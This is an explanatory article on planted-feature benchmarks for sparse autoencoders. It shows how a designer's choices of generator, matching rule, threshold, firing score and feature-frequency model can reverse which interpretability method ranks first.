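# How ground-truth conventions in planted-feature benchmarks decide which interpretability method wins

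## What a planted-feature benchmark is and what its designer decides

A planted-feature benchmark tests interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. The designer chooses a set of features, called planted features, and generates artificial data from them. The designer then gives a method the data without revealing the features and checks how well the method recovers them. Depending on the method, a planted feature may be a direction in the space of a network's activations (the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next) or an input variable that the designer made relevant to a prediction.

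Designers plant features because the true features of a large language model are unknown, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. For the same reason, the field mostly judges its methods by indirect scores. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead pick a specific task, build a reference dictionary from the concepts relevant to it, and compare methods against that dictionary. The drawback is that the dictionary covers only the concepts somebody thought of beforehand.

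Researchers have not settled what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind, though they conceded that it was slightly circular. Because they had no ground truth, they made synthetic data. Each data point was a list of feature values, and each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress each list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it.

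With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features fired. When all of them fired all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was silent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In these experiments the designers chose the feature values and the network learned the directions. Elhage and colleagues described finding the directions from the activations alone as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. To test a method on that problem, a designer has to plant the directions as well.

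### The generating equation

Benchmarks with planted directions mostly build each sample x from some version of one equation:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b + ε

Each d is a planted direction, usually a vector of length one. Each c is a coefficient that sets how strongly that feature appears in a given sample, and most coefficients are zero on most samples. A feature's firing probability is the share of samples on which its coefficient is above zero. The bias b is a constant vector added to every sample, and ε is random noise drawn afresh for each sample. Many generators omit the bias, the noise or both. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has a bias but no separate noise term, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) has neither.

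For example, a benchmark might have three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). On one sample, feature 1 fires with coefficient 2, feature 3 fires with coefficient 1, and feature 2 does not fire. The weighted sum of the directions is (2.6, 0.8). Adding a bias of (0.5, 0) and noise of (−0.1, 0.1) gives (3.0, 0.9), which is all the method receives for that sample.

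Even without the bias and the noise, the sample (2.6, 0.8) is hard to decode. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and the overlap distorts any simple readout. Projecting the sample onto d₁ gives 2.6, although the true coefficient is 2, and projecting it onto d₂ gives 0.8, although feature 2 did not fire. This interference is called superposition noise. A worse problem is that (2.6, 0.8) also equals 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ exactly, so "features 1 and 2 fired" fits the sample as well as the truth does, with the same number of active features. Only the designer's records show which features actually fired. Published benchmarks use many more dimensions, where such an exact coincidence is unlikely, but partial ones remain.

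### Sparse autoencoders

The method that most of these benchmarks test is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that tries to run the generating equation backwards. Its encoder turns a sample into a long list of latent activations z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the sample from the few that remain:

zⱼ = σ(eⱼ · (x − b′) + aⱼ)

x̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + b′

A latent is one unit j of this network. It has encoder weights eⱼ and aⱼ, a learned direction wⱼ, and an activation zⱼ on each sample. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, and b′ is a learned offset. The set of all the w's is the learned dictionary. The decoder has the same shape as the generating equation, and the hope is that each w will settle on some planted d while its z follows the matching c. Nothing in the training rewards this directly. Training minimises a loss that looks only at the samples:

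‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises latent activity. Many versions add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a plain sparse autoencoder (SAE) on planted directions in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report for their company, Conjecture. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, made some features more common than others, and trained the SAE on the resulting data. They were slightly surprised that it found the planted directions. To score recovery, they found the most similar latent for each planted direction and averaged those similarities. Recovery was good for sparsity penalties λ between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the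 true one. Even in this early test, an SAE with too weak a penalty reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly.

The authors then ran the same method on a small six-layer language model, and the diagnostic plots looked so different that they could not tell whether they had found anything. Several of the reasons they suspected involved their own generator, which may have had too little superposition or too narrow a range of firing probabilities. One of them later strongly suspected that the plots differed because the SAEs for the language model had been undertrained.

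Since then the SAE has branched into variants, which differ mainly in how they keep the latents sparse.

- L1 is the original form. The penalty is the sum of the latent activations, which has the side effect of shrinking them. One commenter on the Conjecture report reduced this to a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2 and pays its squared error plus its own size: the best it can do is 1.5.
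- TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest latents on every sample, setting the others to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut over a whole batch of samples, so k becomes an average and a complicated sample can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. Above the threshold the value passes unchanged, and below it the latent is silent.
- Matryoshka trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the data without help from the latents after it. This pushes common, general features into the early latents.
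- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction fits the sample best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has made k picks.

Two quantities turn up in nearly every comparison of these variants. L0 is the average number of features or latents active on a sample, so it applies to the planted truth and to the SAE alike. For the truth it is simply the sum of the firing probabilities: Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features that each fire with probability 0.00625, which makes an L0 of 20. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

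explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over samples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average sample every time scores 0. No planted direction appears anywhere in the formula, which is why researchers can compute it on real models, and also why it cannot show by itself that a method found the right features. In the setting with equal firing probabilities, Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE that explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

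The three-feature example shows how the choice of score can decide which method wins. Suppose a TopK SAE and a Matching Pursuit SAE both have the planted directions as their dictionaries, each may use two latents, and TopK's encoder only projects the sample onto each direction. For the sample (2.6, 0.8), the projections are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, so TopK keeps latents 1 and 3. That is the right pair, so TopK wins on which features fired, but its reconstruction, 2.6d₁ + 2.2d₃ = (3.92, 1.76), is poor. Matching Pursuit takes latent 1 first, subtracts 2.6d₁ to leave (0, 0.8), and then takes latent 2. Its reconstruction is exact, so it wins on explained variance, but latent 2 is the wrong feature.

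The example is contrived, because a trained TopK encoder would learn better weights than a bare projection. But the same split appears at scale. Of the five variants that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on recovering the planted features.

### Where the designer chooses

A designer makes decisions at four stages. The first is the generator, where the designer chooses how many directions to plant, in how many dimensions, how often and how strongly each one fires, and whether features fire independently. Three generators from 2026 illustrate the range of choices.

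| | Planted features | Dimensions | L0 of the truth | Coefficient of an active feature | Bias | Latents in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | log-normal | none | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | bell curve cut off at zero, mean between 4 and 5 | random direction, length 0.5 | 4,096 |
| Activation-outlier study | 100 | 50 | exactly 5 | at least 0.5, half-normal above that | one entry, varied on purpose | 100 |

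The last row comes from *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which needed an explicit bias because it studies the effect of that bias. The number of SAE latents, in the right-hand column, matters as much as the other choices. Two of the designers gave the SAE as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave it a quarter as many, arguing that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features.

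Because of that shortfall, the designer has to decide at the second stage which planted features belong on the answer list, the list of features a method has to find. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own latent. Chanin, using the same generator, assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features, which are the most frequent. He also builds a "perfect oracle" from exactly those features' directions and their true coefficients, and it scores 1.0 for recovery by construction. If the answer list included all 16,384 features, the same oracle would recover 25% of them.

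The designer next chooses a matching rule, which determines when a latent counts as having found a feature. Korznikov and colleagues look up the nearest latent for each planted direction and allow two directions to share a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents and features one to one and report the mean similarity of the pairs, called the matched cosine. They also report firing F1, which measures how closely the samples a latent fires on match those its feature fires on. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that recovery percentages in different papers depend on different generators, architectures and matching criteria, and do not represent a common recovery rate.

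Finally, the designer decides whether to count every feature equally or give important features more weight. The toy models of 2022 weighted each feature by importance in their training loss, and in one experiment with 20 features, each importance was 0.7 times the one before. If a designer used those weights for scoring, a method that found only the top five features would score 83%, compared with 25% under equal weighting. Explained variance also weights features implicitly, because a feature that fires often and strongly accounts for more of the variance.

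Benchmarks for attribution methods, which score how much each input variable mattered to a model's output, have the same stages. The designer might generate medical records in which the diagnosis depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to shoe size, train a model on them, and penalize a method that gives shoe size a high score. Even this simple answer list can be wrong, because a model can sometimes make better predictions by using a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that helps cancel the noise in another input.

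### Conventions, settings, proxies and assumptions

A ground-truth convention is a designer's choice, not determined by the data, about what counts as the true answer or as having found it. For example, SynthSAEBench arranges many of its features in trees, where a child can fire only when its parent does. Suppose the parent is "dog" and the child is "golden retriever", their directions are at right angles, and each has coefficient 1 whenever it fires. Every retriever sample then contains the sum of the two directions. A single latent pointing along that sum can reconstruct the sample, while the planted description needs two active features. Both descriptions fit the data, and the merged one is sparser, but the designer's convention treats the two separate directions as the truth. The merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so it counts as a match at a threshold of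 0.7 but not at 0.8.

A tuning setting is a choice about the method under test, such as the penalty λ, the k in TopK or the learning rate. Once the score is fixed, anybody can check which value is better. The Conjecture report divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which made a good λ harder to find, and one of its authors later regretted the choice. This mistake affected training but did not change the planted answer. The number of latents is normally a tuning setting, but it becomes one of the designer's rules when a benchmark prescribes 4,096 for every entrant.

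When there is no planted answer, researchers use indirect scores called proxy metrics. Sparse probing, for instance, measures how well a few latents can predict a labelled property such as the language of a text. Researchers can check whether a proxy tracks feature recovery by computing it on synthetic data and comparing the result with the planted truth, as Chanin does for several popular proxies. This check can't test the designer's conventions, because they define the planted truth.

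Factual assumptions are claims about real models that evidence could in principle refute. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Another is that a few features fire often and most fire rarely. Generators build in such assumptions, and designers are currently partly guessing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the degree of superposition to match a language model. They defend their benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails on synthetic data built to suit it is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This is a good reason to worry about a method that fails, but it is less useful for ranking two methods that both partly succeed, because their order may depend on the numbers the designer had to guess.

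## Matching learned features to planted ones

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the designer has to pair them with the planted features before scoring. Most benchmarks start from a table of cosine similarities between learned and planted directions. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

Suppose a benchmark plants "dog", "golden retriever" and "snow" at right angles to one another, and an SAE with three latents ends up like this:

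| | Dog | Golden retriever | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Latent 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Latent 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.95 |

Latent 1 is the merged latent from the earlier dog example. Latent 2 has learned almost nothing. Latent 3 points in almost the opposite direction from snow. Another SAE has three mediocre latents, each with a cosine of 0.75 to its own feature and 0 to the other two. Which SAE is better depends on the scoring rule.

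### Reading the cosine table

The most lenient rule matches each planted feature to its nearest latent. If we ignore signs for now, dog and golden retriever both match latent 1 at 0.71, and snow matches latent 3 at 0.95. The first SAE's mean is therefore 0.79, higher than the rival's 0.75.

One-to-one matching pairs each latent with only one feature. Of the six ways to pair three latents with three features, the one with the highest total cosine matches latent 1 to golden retriever (0.71), latent 2 to dog (0.20) and latent 3 to snow (0.95). The mean drops to 0.62, and the rival wins. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, which is essential at scale because even 20 latents and 20 features allow more than 10¹⁸ pairings. A greedy method that took the highest remaining cosine at each step might have matched latent 1 to dog and left golden retriever with 0.10,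 for a mean of 0.59.

The matched cosine in SynthSAEBench is the mean under this one-to-one matching, with signs dropped:

matched cosine = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The sum runs over the matched pairs, L is the number of latents and N the number of planted features.

Applying a threshold to the cosines gives a count of recovered features. At 0.7, the nearest-latent rule counts all three features as recovered for each SAE, while one-to-one matching counts two for the first SAE and three for the second. At 0.8, the first SAE recovers only snow and the second recovers nothing under either rule.

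The matching rule matters less as the threshold rises. If one latent has a cosine of at least t with two planted directions, those directions must have a cosine of at least 2t² − 1 with each other. At t = 0.7 this minimum is just below zero, so two features at right angles can share a latent, as dog and golden retriever do here. The minimum rises to 0.28 at t = 0.8 and 0.62 at t = 0.9. Korznikov and colleagues' benchmark uses the 0.8 threshold, and each of its planted directions has about seven others close enough to share a latent with it, so allowing sharing could in principle affect the count.

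Dropping the signs overstated how well latent 3 matches snow. The activations of an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so a latent that points away from snow can never add snow to a reconstruction. It can help only by firing when there is no snow, to cancel the snow that the SAE's constant offset adds to every sample. With signed cosines, snow's nearest latent is latent 2, at 0.30. Absolute cosines make sense for methods that allow negative activations, such as the iSAE, one of the baselines that Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond SAEs*.

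| Rule | First SAE | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest latent, absolute cosine | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| One-to-one, absolute cosine | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Nearest latent, signed cosine | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| One-to-one, signed cosine | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| One-to-one, absolute cosine above 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one, absolute cosine above 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each latent has both encoder weights and a decoder direction, so the designer also has to choose which to put in the table. SynthSAEBench uses the decoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) uses the encoder, with the nearest-latent rule and a threshold of 0.95. The encoder and decoder directions can differ even in a perfect SAE. If the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), detecting the first feature without interference from the second requires encoder weights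 at right angles to the second, along (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine with the first planted direction is only 0.8, so a latent that detects the feature perfectly would fail the threshold. The problem should be small in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, which has only 1,000 planted features in 768 dimensions and deliberately spreads them out.

### Uniqueness and firing F1

Uniqueness, another SynthSAEBench score, is the number of different planted features among the latents' best matches, divided by the number of latents. In the small table, latents 2 and 3 both match snow best, so uniqueness is 2/3. The score drops when several latents match the same feature, but not when one latent represents two features, as latent 1 does. It also counts weak matches, such as latent 2's 0.30. On SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, the Matching Pursuit SAE has a uniqueness of 0.76, so about a quarter of its latents add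 no new feature to the count.

To compute firing F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the cosines only to pair each latent with the planted feature nearest to it in direction. They then treat the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and the benchmark averages it over latents.

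Suppose dog fires on 20 samples out of 100, golden retriever on 5 of those 20, and snow on 10. If latent 1 fires on all 20 dog samples and no others, its F1 as a dog detector is 1. As a golden retriever detector, it has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Its cosines with the two features are equal, so a tiny change in its direction would decide which F1 it gets. If latent 3 works in the roundabout way described above, it fires on exactly the 90 samples without snow, so its F1 as a snow detector is 0, despite an absolute cosine of 0.95.

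### What random directions score

A cosine of 0.4 looks like partial success, but a random dictionary can reach it if there are few enough dimensions. Two random directions in D dimensions have a cosine that is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. Given one planted direction and N random latents, the expected number of cosines above t/√D is about N · e^(−t²/2), leaving out a factor that changes slowly. This number falls to one when t = √(2 ln N), so the best cosine among the N is near

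√(2 ln N / D)

SynthSAEBench uses N = 16,384 and D = 768, so ln N is 9.70 and the formula gives 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that a planted direction in their benchmark has, on average, a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. This is the same calculation with planted directions in place of latents, and their exact formula, based on the beta distribution, accounts for the small difference. The approximation they print, √(ln N / D), lacks the factor of 2 and would give 0.11, which does not match their reported figure.

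For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the approximation gives a chance level of 0.40 and the exact distribution gives a little under 0.37. A mean nearest-latent cosine of 0.37 would therefore be about chance level there, although it would be well above chance in 768 dimensions. The number of latents matters much less than the number of dimensions. Doubling the latents to 6,400 raises the chance level by less than 0.02.

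Published scores look different with the chance level subtracted. On the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, where chance is about 0.15, an L1 SAE with 16,000 latents scored a mean best match of 0.205 and a JumpReLU SAE scored 0.237. These SAEs got roughly 7% and 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while TopK, at 0.983, got 98% of the way. The threshold count gave the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs 0% each, so it could not rank them, but it arguably reflected more accurately how little they had found.

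### Recovery at 0.90 and at 0.95

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 random directions in 64 dimensions and trained L1 SAEs on the resulting data. In most settings, some features came in nested parent-child pairs, like dog and golden retriever. Plascencia wanted to map when an SAE recovers the planted dictionary and when it merges parent and child into one latent. Full recovery meant that each of the 256 features had its own latent, with a signed cosine of at least 0.95 between the two.

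None of the 200 fits achieved full recovery, and none contained a merged latent by the study's definition. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions did not resemble any planted feature. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing, and 3,300 further fits with a more common optimiser produced no full recoveries or merges.

The 200 fits cover ten settings with 20 random initialisations each. Six of them nest half of the candidate pairs and vary the sparsity penalty λ or the number of latents:

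| λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or more | Features at 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The other four settings all use λ = 0.01 and have practically no features above 0.90.

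The last two columns use different matching rules. The 0.95 count is one-to-one, while the 0.90 count matches each planted feature to its nearest latent, so features can share a latent. The choice of rule makes almost no difference, because two planted directions would need a cosine of at least 0.62 to share a latent at 0.90. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the chance that any pair is that close is below one in a thousand. The gap between the columns therefore comes from the threshold. Over all 200 fits, 215 of the 51,200 possible feature recoveries (0.4%) pass at 0.95, and about eight times as many, roughly 1,700 (3.3%), pass at 0.90.

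The larger dictionary ranks first and λ = 0.003 second whether the threshold is 0.90 or 0.95, though so few features pass 0.95 that the count barely separates the other settings. Ranking by median cosine instead of the count reverses the top two. It also puts λ = 0.01 ahead of λ = 0.001 with 256 latents, although λ = 0.01 has no feature above 0.90 and λ = 0.001 has about 15 per fit. The median describes a typical feature, which neither of these settings recovers, and random latents would reach a median of about 0.35. The count is the better guide for somebody who wants at least some usable latents.

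### Two scores called MCC

Researchers use the abbreviation MCC for two different quantities. In SynthSAEBench it stands for "mean correlation coefficient" and means matched cosine. Choi and colleagues use it for "mean coefficient correlation", and they call matched cosine DCS, for decoder cosine similarity. Their MCC keeps the one-to-one matching by direction but then compares activations:

coefficient correlation = average over matched pairs of corr(zⱼ, cᵢ)

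corr is the Pearson correlation, over samples, between a latent's activation and the planted coefficient. A latent whose activation is always half the planted coefficient still scores 1.

The two scores can be far apart on the same SAE. Choi and colleagues planted between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active on each sample. In the hardest setting where all features fired equally often, a TopK SAE had a matched cosine of 0.181 and a coefficient correlation of 0.023. Both scores are barely better than chance, which is about 0.15 for the cosine and close to zero for the correlation. A reader who saw an MCC of 0.18 in one paper and 0.02 in another would wrongly conclude that the first SAE did better.

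With 6,144 features, an L1 SAE had a matched cosine of 0.970 but a coefficient correlation of only 0.780. To find the cause, Choi and colleagues froze the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder's output with sparse coefficients optimized separately for each sample. The correlation rose to 0.962, so most of the shortfall came from the encoder.

Re-solving for the coefficients can reverse a ranking. With 3,072 features, the L1 and TopK SAEs had nearly equal matched cosines, 0.983 and 0.982. TopK had the higher coefficient correlation, 0.862 to 0.833, but L1 led 0.975 to 0.947 after the coefficients were re-solved. TopK would therefore win a benchmark that scores the SAE as trained, while L1 would win one that lets users replace the encoder.

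### What happens as L0 rises

The best sparsity setting also depends on whether direction or firing is scored. Chanin plotted both scores for five SAE variants at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matched cosine either rose gently or levelled off as L0 increased, and stayed above 0.55. Firing F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for the Matryoshka SAE. For the other four it declined as L0 increased, so their best F1 was at or near the sparse end.

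The decline is easiest to see with a rare feature. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 10 others. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. At a higher L0, more latents have to fire on every sample, and this one now fires on 95 of the 100 but also on 95 samples where the feature is absent. Recall rises to 0.95, but precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.66, even though the latent's direction may not have changed.

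The benchmark's published scores show the effect between two neighbouring settings:

| | Matched cosine at L0 20 | Firing F1 at L0 20 | Matched cosine at L0 25 | Firing F1 at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.753 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| JumpReLU | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.746 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.675 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| L1 | 0.583 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

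Raising L0 from 20 to 25 lowers BatchTopK's firing F1 by almost 0.09 but slightly raises its matched cosine. BatchTopK has the highest matched cosine at 20, but Matryoshka has the highest at 25 and the highest F1 at both settings. Matching Pursuit has a higher matched cosine than L1 but a lower F1 at both settings. These gaps are larger than the variation between training runs, so noise does not explain the reversals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish results for both settings because users can choose the L0 at which an SAE works best, but the best L0 depends on the score.

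Firing F1 also depends on what counts as firing. SynthSAEBench counts any activation above zero, which matters a great deal for SAEs that leave many weak activations. In Plascencia's setting with λ = 0.003, the average latent was active on 45% of samples by a similarly strict rule, whereas no planted feature fired on more than about 3%. A latent that fires on 45% of samples cannot have an F1 above 0.13, even if its direction is perfect. A modest cutoff might raise its F1 a lot.

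Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do allow such a cutoff for the supervised classifiers they compare with SAEs. These classifiers train on the true labels and reach a mean F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. Part of the gap may arise because each classifier's firing threshold is tuned to maximise F1, while the threshold for SAE latents is zero.

### Direction or firing

Firing is the natural target when researchers want to use a latent as a monitor, for instance to flag texts in which a model represents some concept. It is also the natural target when they label latents by the texts that activate them, since spurious firings would mislead the labeller. Direction matters more for editing a model by adding a feature to its activations or removing one.

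Matched cosine alone cannot show that an SAE works. In one deliberately broken control, Chanin shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Every latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The set of directions is the same, so the formula for matched cosine gives the same value. Firing F1 as SynthSAEBench defines it would fall sharply, because each latent would be matched to the wrong feature.

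Still, direction should arguably come first when the purpose is to compare training methods. Choi and colleagues found that solving for the coefficients again after training could fix poor ones, but not if the directions were bad. For the TopK SAE, which had a matched cosine of 0.181, the correlation was only 0.023 after this step. The step requires running an optimiser on every sample, and its success on clean synthetic data with a nearly complete dictionary may not carry over to an SAE that is missing most of the features.

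The Matching Pursuit SAE shows the risk of relying too much on direction. Although it already chooses its latents step by step on each sample, it has the lowest firing F1 of the five variants on SynthSAEBench. Choi and colleagues saw a similar split on real vision and language models, where they had no planted truth and instead compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. Matching Pursuit ranked second of seven methods on matched cosine but sixth on coefficient correlation. Some of its agreement in direction may come from duplicate latents, which were common in its dictionaries. When Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a version of their own method, its matched cosine between seeds fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on one model. Duplicates can match other duplicates when both dictionaries are learned, but one-to-one matching against a planted dictionary pairs only one copy with the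 feature and matches the other to a leftover feature.

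## How often planted features fire

Besides a matching rule, a benchmark designer has to choose how often each planted feature fires, which affects which features an SAE learns. Most generators set these frequencies using one of three models.

The constant model gives every feature the same firing probability. Korznikov and colleagues use it in one of their two settings.

The log-uniform model spreads the logarithms of the firing probabilities evenly between two limits. In the other setting, the limits are 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, so the most common features fire on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. The mean probability stays close to the 0.00625 of the constant setting, which keeps L0 at about 20, but the most common 23% of features produce about 90% of all firings, and the rarer half produce less than 1%.

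The Zipfian model ranks the features and makes the probability a power of the rank:

pᵣ = C · r^(−β)

C sets the overall level, and the exponent β sets how fast the probabilities fall. With β = 1, the hundredth feature fires a hundredth as often as the first. With β = 0.5, it fires a tenth as often, and β = 0 gives the constant model again. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 0.5 in SynthSAEBench, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Choi and colleagues compare 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

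| | Planted features | Most frequent feature | Rarest feature | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, constant | 3,200 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 20 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, log-uniform | 3,200 | 6% | 0.0003% | 20 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, β = 0.5 | 16,384 | 40% | 0.05% | 34 |
| Choi and colleagues, β = 0 | 3,072 | 2% | 2% | 60 |
| Choi and colleagues, β = 1 | 3,072 | 100% | 0.2% | 49 |

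The last row shows 100% because probabilities are capped at 1. For β = 1, the formula gives the first six features probabilities above 1, so they fire on every sample. The cap lowers L0 from the intended 60 to about 49.

"Rare" refers to very different firing rates in these benchmarks. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire about as often as the median feature in the log-uniform setting.

### Why rare features are hard to learn

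An SAE learns a latent's direction wⱼ from the gradient of the reconstruction error, which is

−2 · E[zⱼ (x − x̂)]

Samples where the latent doesn't fire contribute nothing to this average. A latent that fires only for a rare feature therefore gets a weak signal, roughly proportional to how often the feature fires. SynthSAEBench trains on batches of 1,024 samples, so a feature that fires 40% of the time appears in about 410 samples of each batch, while one that fires 0.05% of the time is missing from most batches.

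Rare features also compete with common ones for latents. Suppose feature A fires on 6% of samples with coefficient 1, and the SAE has removed all but 10% of its squared error. Feature B fires on 0.05% of samples, also with coefficient 1, and the SAE misses it completely. A contributes 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 to the average squared error, and B contributes 0.0005. A spare latent that removes A's remaining error reduces the loss twelve times as much as one that learns B, so training favours a second latent for A.

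If only frequency mattered, an SAE would learn features in order from most to least frequent and stop before learning them all. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) calls this pattern prefix recovery and sets up a test of it for TopK SAEs, with frequency exponents from 0.8 to 2.4.

### TopK wins with both equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues changed only the firing model between their two settings. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with a target L0 of 20, which matched the true L0. The table gives the recovery rates at their 0.8 threshold.

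| | Constant | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

TopK ranks first in both columns, but it lost more than half of its features when the firing model changed to unequal frequencies. The other three methods recovered a few hundred features that they had missed before. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent, though Matryoshka found slightly more in the middle of the frequency range and missed some of the most frequent ones.

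A rough calculation suggests why. If an SAE recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of the log-uniform features, its cut-off would be a firing probability of about 0.03. For TopK, which recovered 43%, the cut-off would be about 0.0009. In the constant setting, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, which is between the two cut-offs, so one would expect TopK to find every feature and the others to find almost none. The size of the gap in the constant setting may therefore depend heavily on the firing probability the designers chose.

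TopK's win is still surprising because BatchTopK can adapt to the number of active features in each sample, while TopK must always use exactly 20 latents. The number of active features averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the hard limit makes training less likely to settle on some other representation, but they did not test this. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, because it did not appear in their comparison with random baselines on a real language model.

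### Matryoshka wins on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a generator in which features depend on one another. For each sample, it draws a normally distributed number for every feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing probability: 0.25 for a probability of 0.4, and 3.29 for a probability of 0.0005. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the branches go three levels below the root. The generator then applies the rule that ties children to their parents. If several siblings would fire, it picks one at random and turns off the others.

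These rules make the children fire less often, so the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 5%. The generator divides 0.05 by 0.2, which gives 0.25, then multiplies by 1.75 to allow for competition from the three siblings. Each child is then a candidate on 43.75% of the parent's firings. After the random choice among siblings, each child fires on 4.5% of samples, a little below the target.

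Many child features must fire less often than the nominal Zipf curve specifies. The features fill the trees level by level in order of frequency, so the least frequent root has four children that should each fire roughly 40% as often as it does. Only one of these children can fire at a time, so together they cannot fire more often than the root, but their target frequencies add up to about 160% of the root's.

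Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE variants with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five random seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. Even the feature with the lowest nominal firing probability would fire about 100,000 times in that many samples, so too few examples can't be the only reason an SAE misses a rare feature. Matryoshka had the best matched cosine and firing F1 over most of the L0 range, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. It did worse at the lowest L0 values, where many of its latents died. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on every score.

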